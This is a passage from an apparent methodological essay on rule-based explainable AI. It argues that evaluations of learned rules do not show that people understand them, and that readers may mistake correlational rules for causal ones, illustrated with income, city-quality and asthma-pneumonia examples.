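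The evaluation measured only accuracy, similarity and the number of rules. No participants read the rules, so the evaluation does not show that people understand them better. We would also expect a higher similarity score from a method designed to increase similarity.

A score that favors rules with similar conditions can reward superfluous ones. One rule that Mahya and Fürnkranz give as an example of greater coherence predicts a high income for people who have a capital gain of at least $5,119, are married, and have "husband" as their relationship entry. The last two conditions are very similar because "husband" almost implies "married", so "married" adds almost nothing. An experiment could test whether readers find such a rule clearer or merely more familiar.

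### Reading "if" as "because"

The most serious misunderstanding would be to mistake a pattern for a cause. Readers may do this because people's own explanations typically appeal to causes, as shown by psychological research that Lage and colleagues cite. Even the word "and" can suggest a causal link, as in "she lost her job and missed a payment".

Users sometimes look for causes that a rule does not give. In a study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), 12 participants commented that the rules were useful and easy to understand, and 12 complained that they were hard to understand because the "reasoning" behind them was missing. Those who complained noticed that the rules gave no reasons, so they were not reading "if" as "because". The comments don't show how many of the satisfied participants had assumed a reason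 of their own.

Ratings of plausibility are hard to interpret for the same reason. Fürnkranz and colleagues cite learned rules that all accurately predict a city's quality of living. People gave high ratings to "many events take place, therefore high quality of living" and low ratings to a rule that required at least one music recording made in the city and at least 22 companies or organizations. People may prefer conditions that could be causes, but familiar associations would explain the ratings just as well. People also gave a high rating to "host city of the Summer Olympics", although cities are probably chosen as hosts partly because they are already prosperous.

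The main experiments on understanding do not show whether people understand what causes the outcome a model predicts. Lage and colleagues asked what follows from the rules, and Rawshan and colleagues asked what a network would predict. Even their questions about changed features concerned the model's output. A person can answer such questions about a loan model correctly and still be wrong about what makes people repay their loans.

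A direct test of what people understand could give participants the rule "history of asthma, therefore lower risk of death" from the pneumonia records. They would predict the model's estimate for a new patient with asthma, then say whether the rule shows that this patient would be safe at home. Among those who predict a low estimate, participants who answer no have understood the rule as a pattern, while those who answer yes have taken it for advice about treatment. A test of prediction alone would give both groups the same score.
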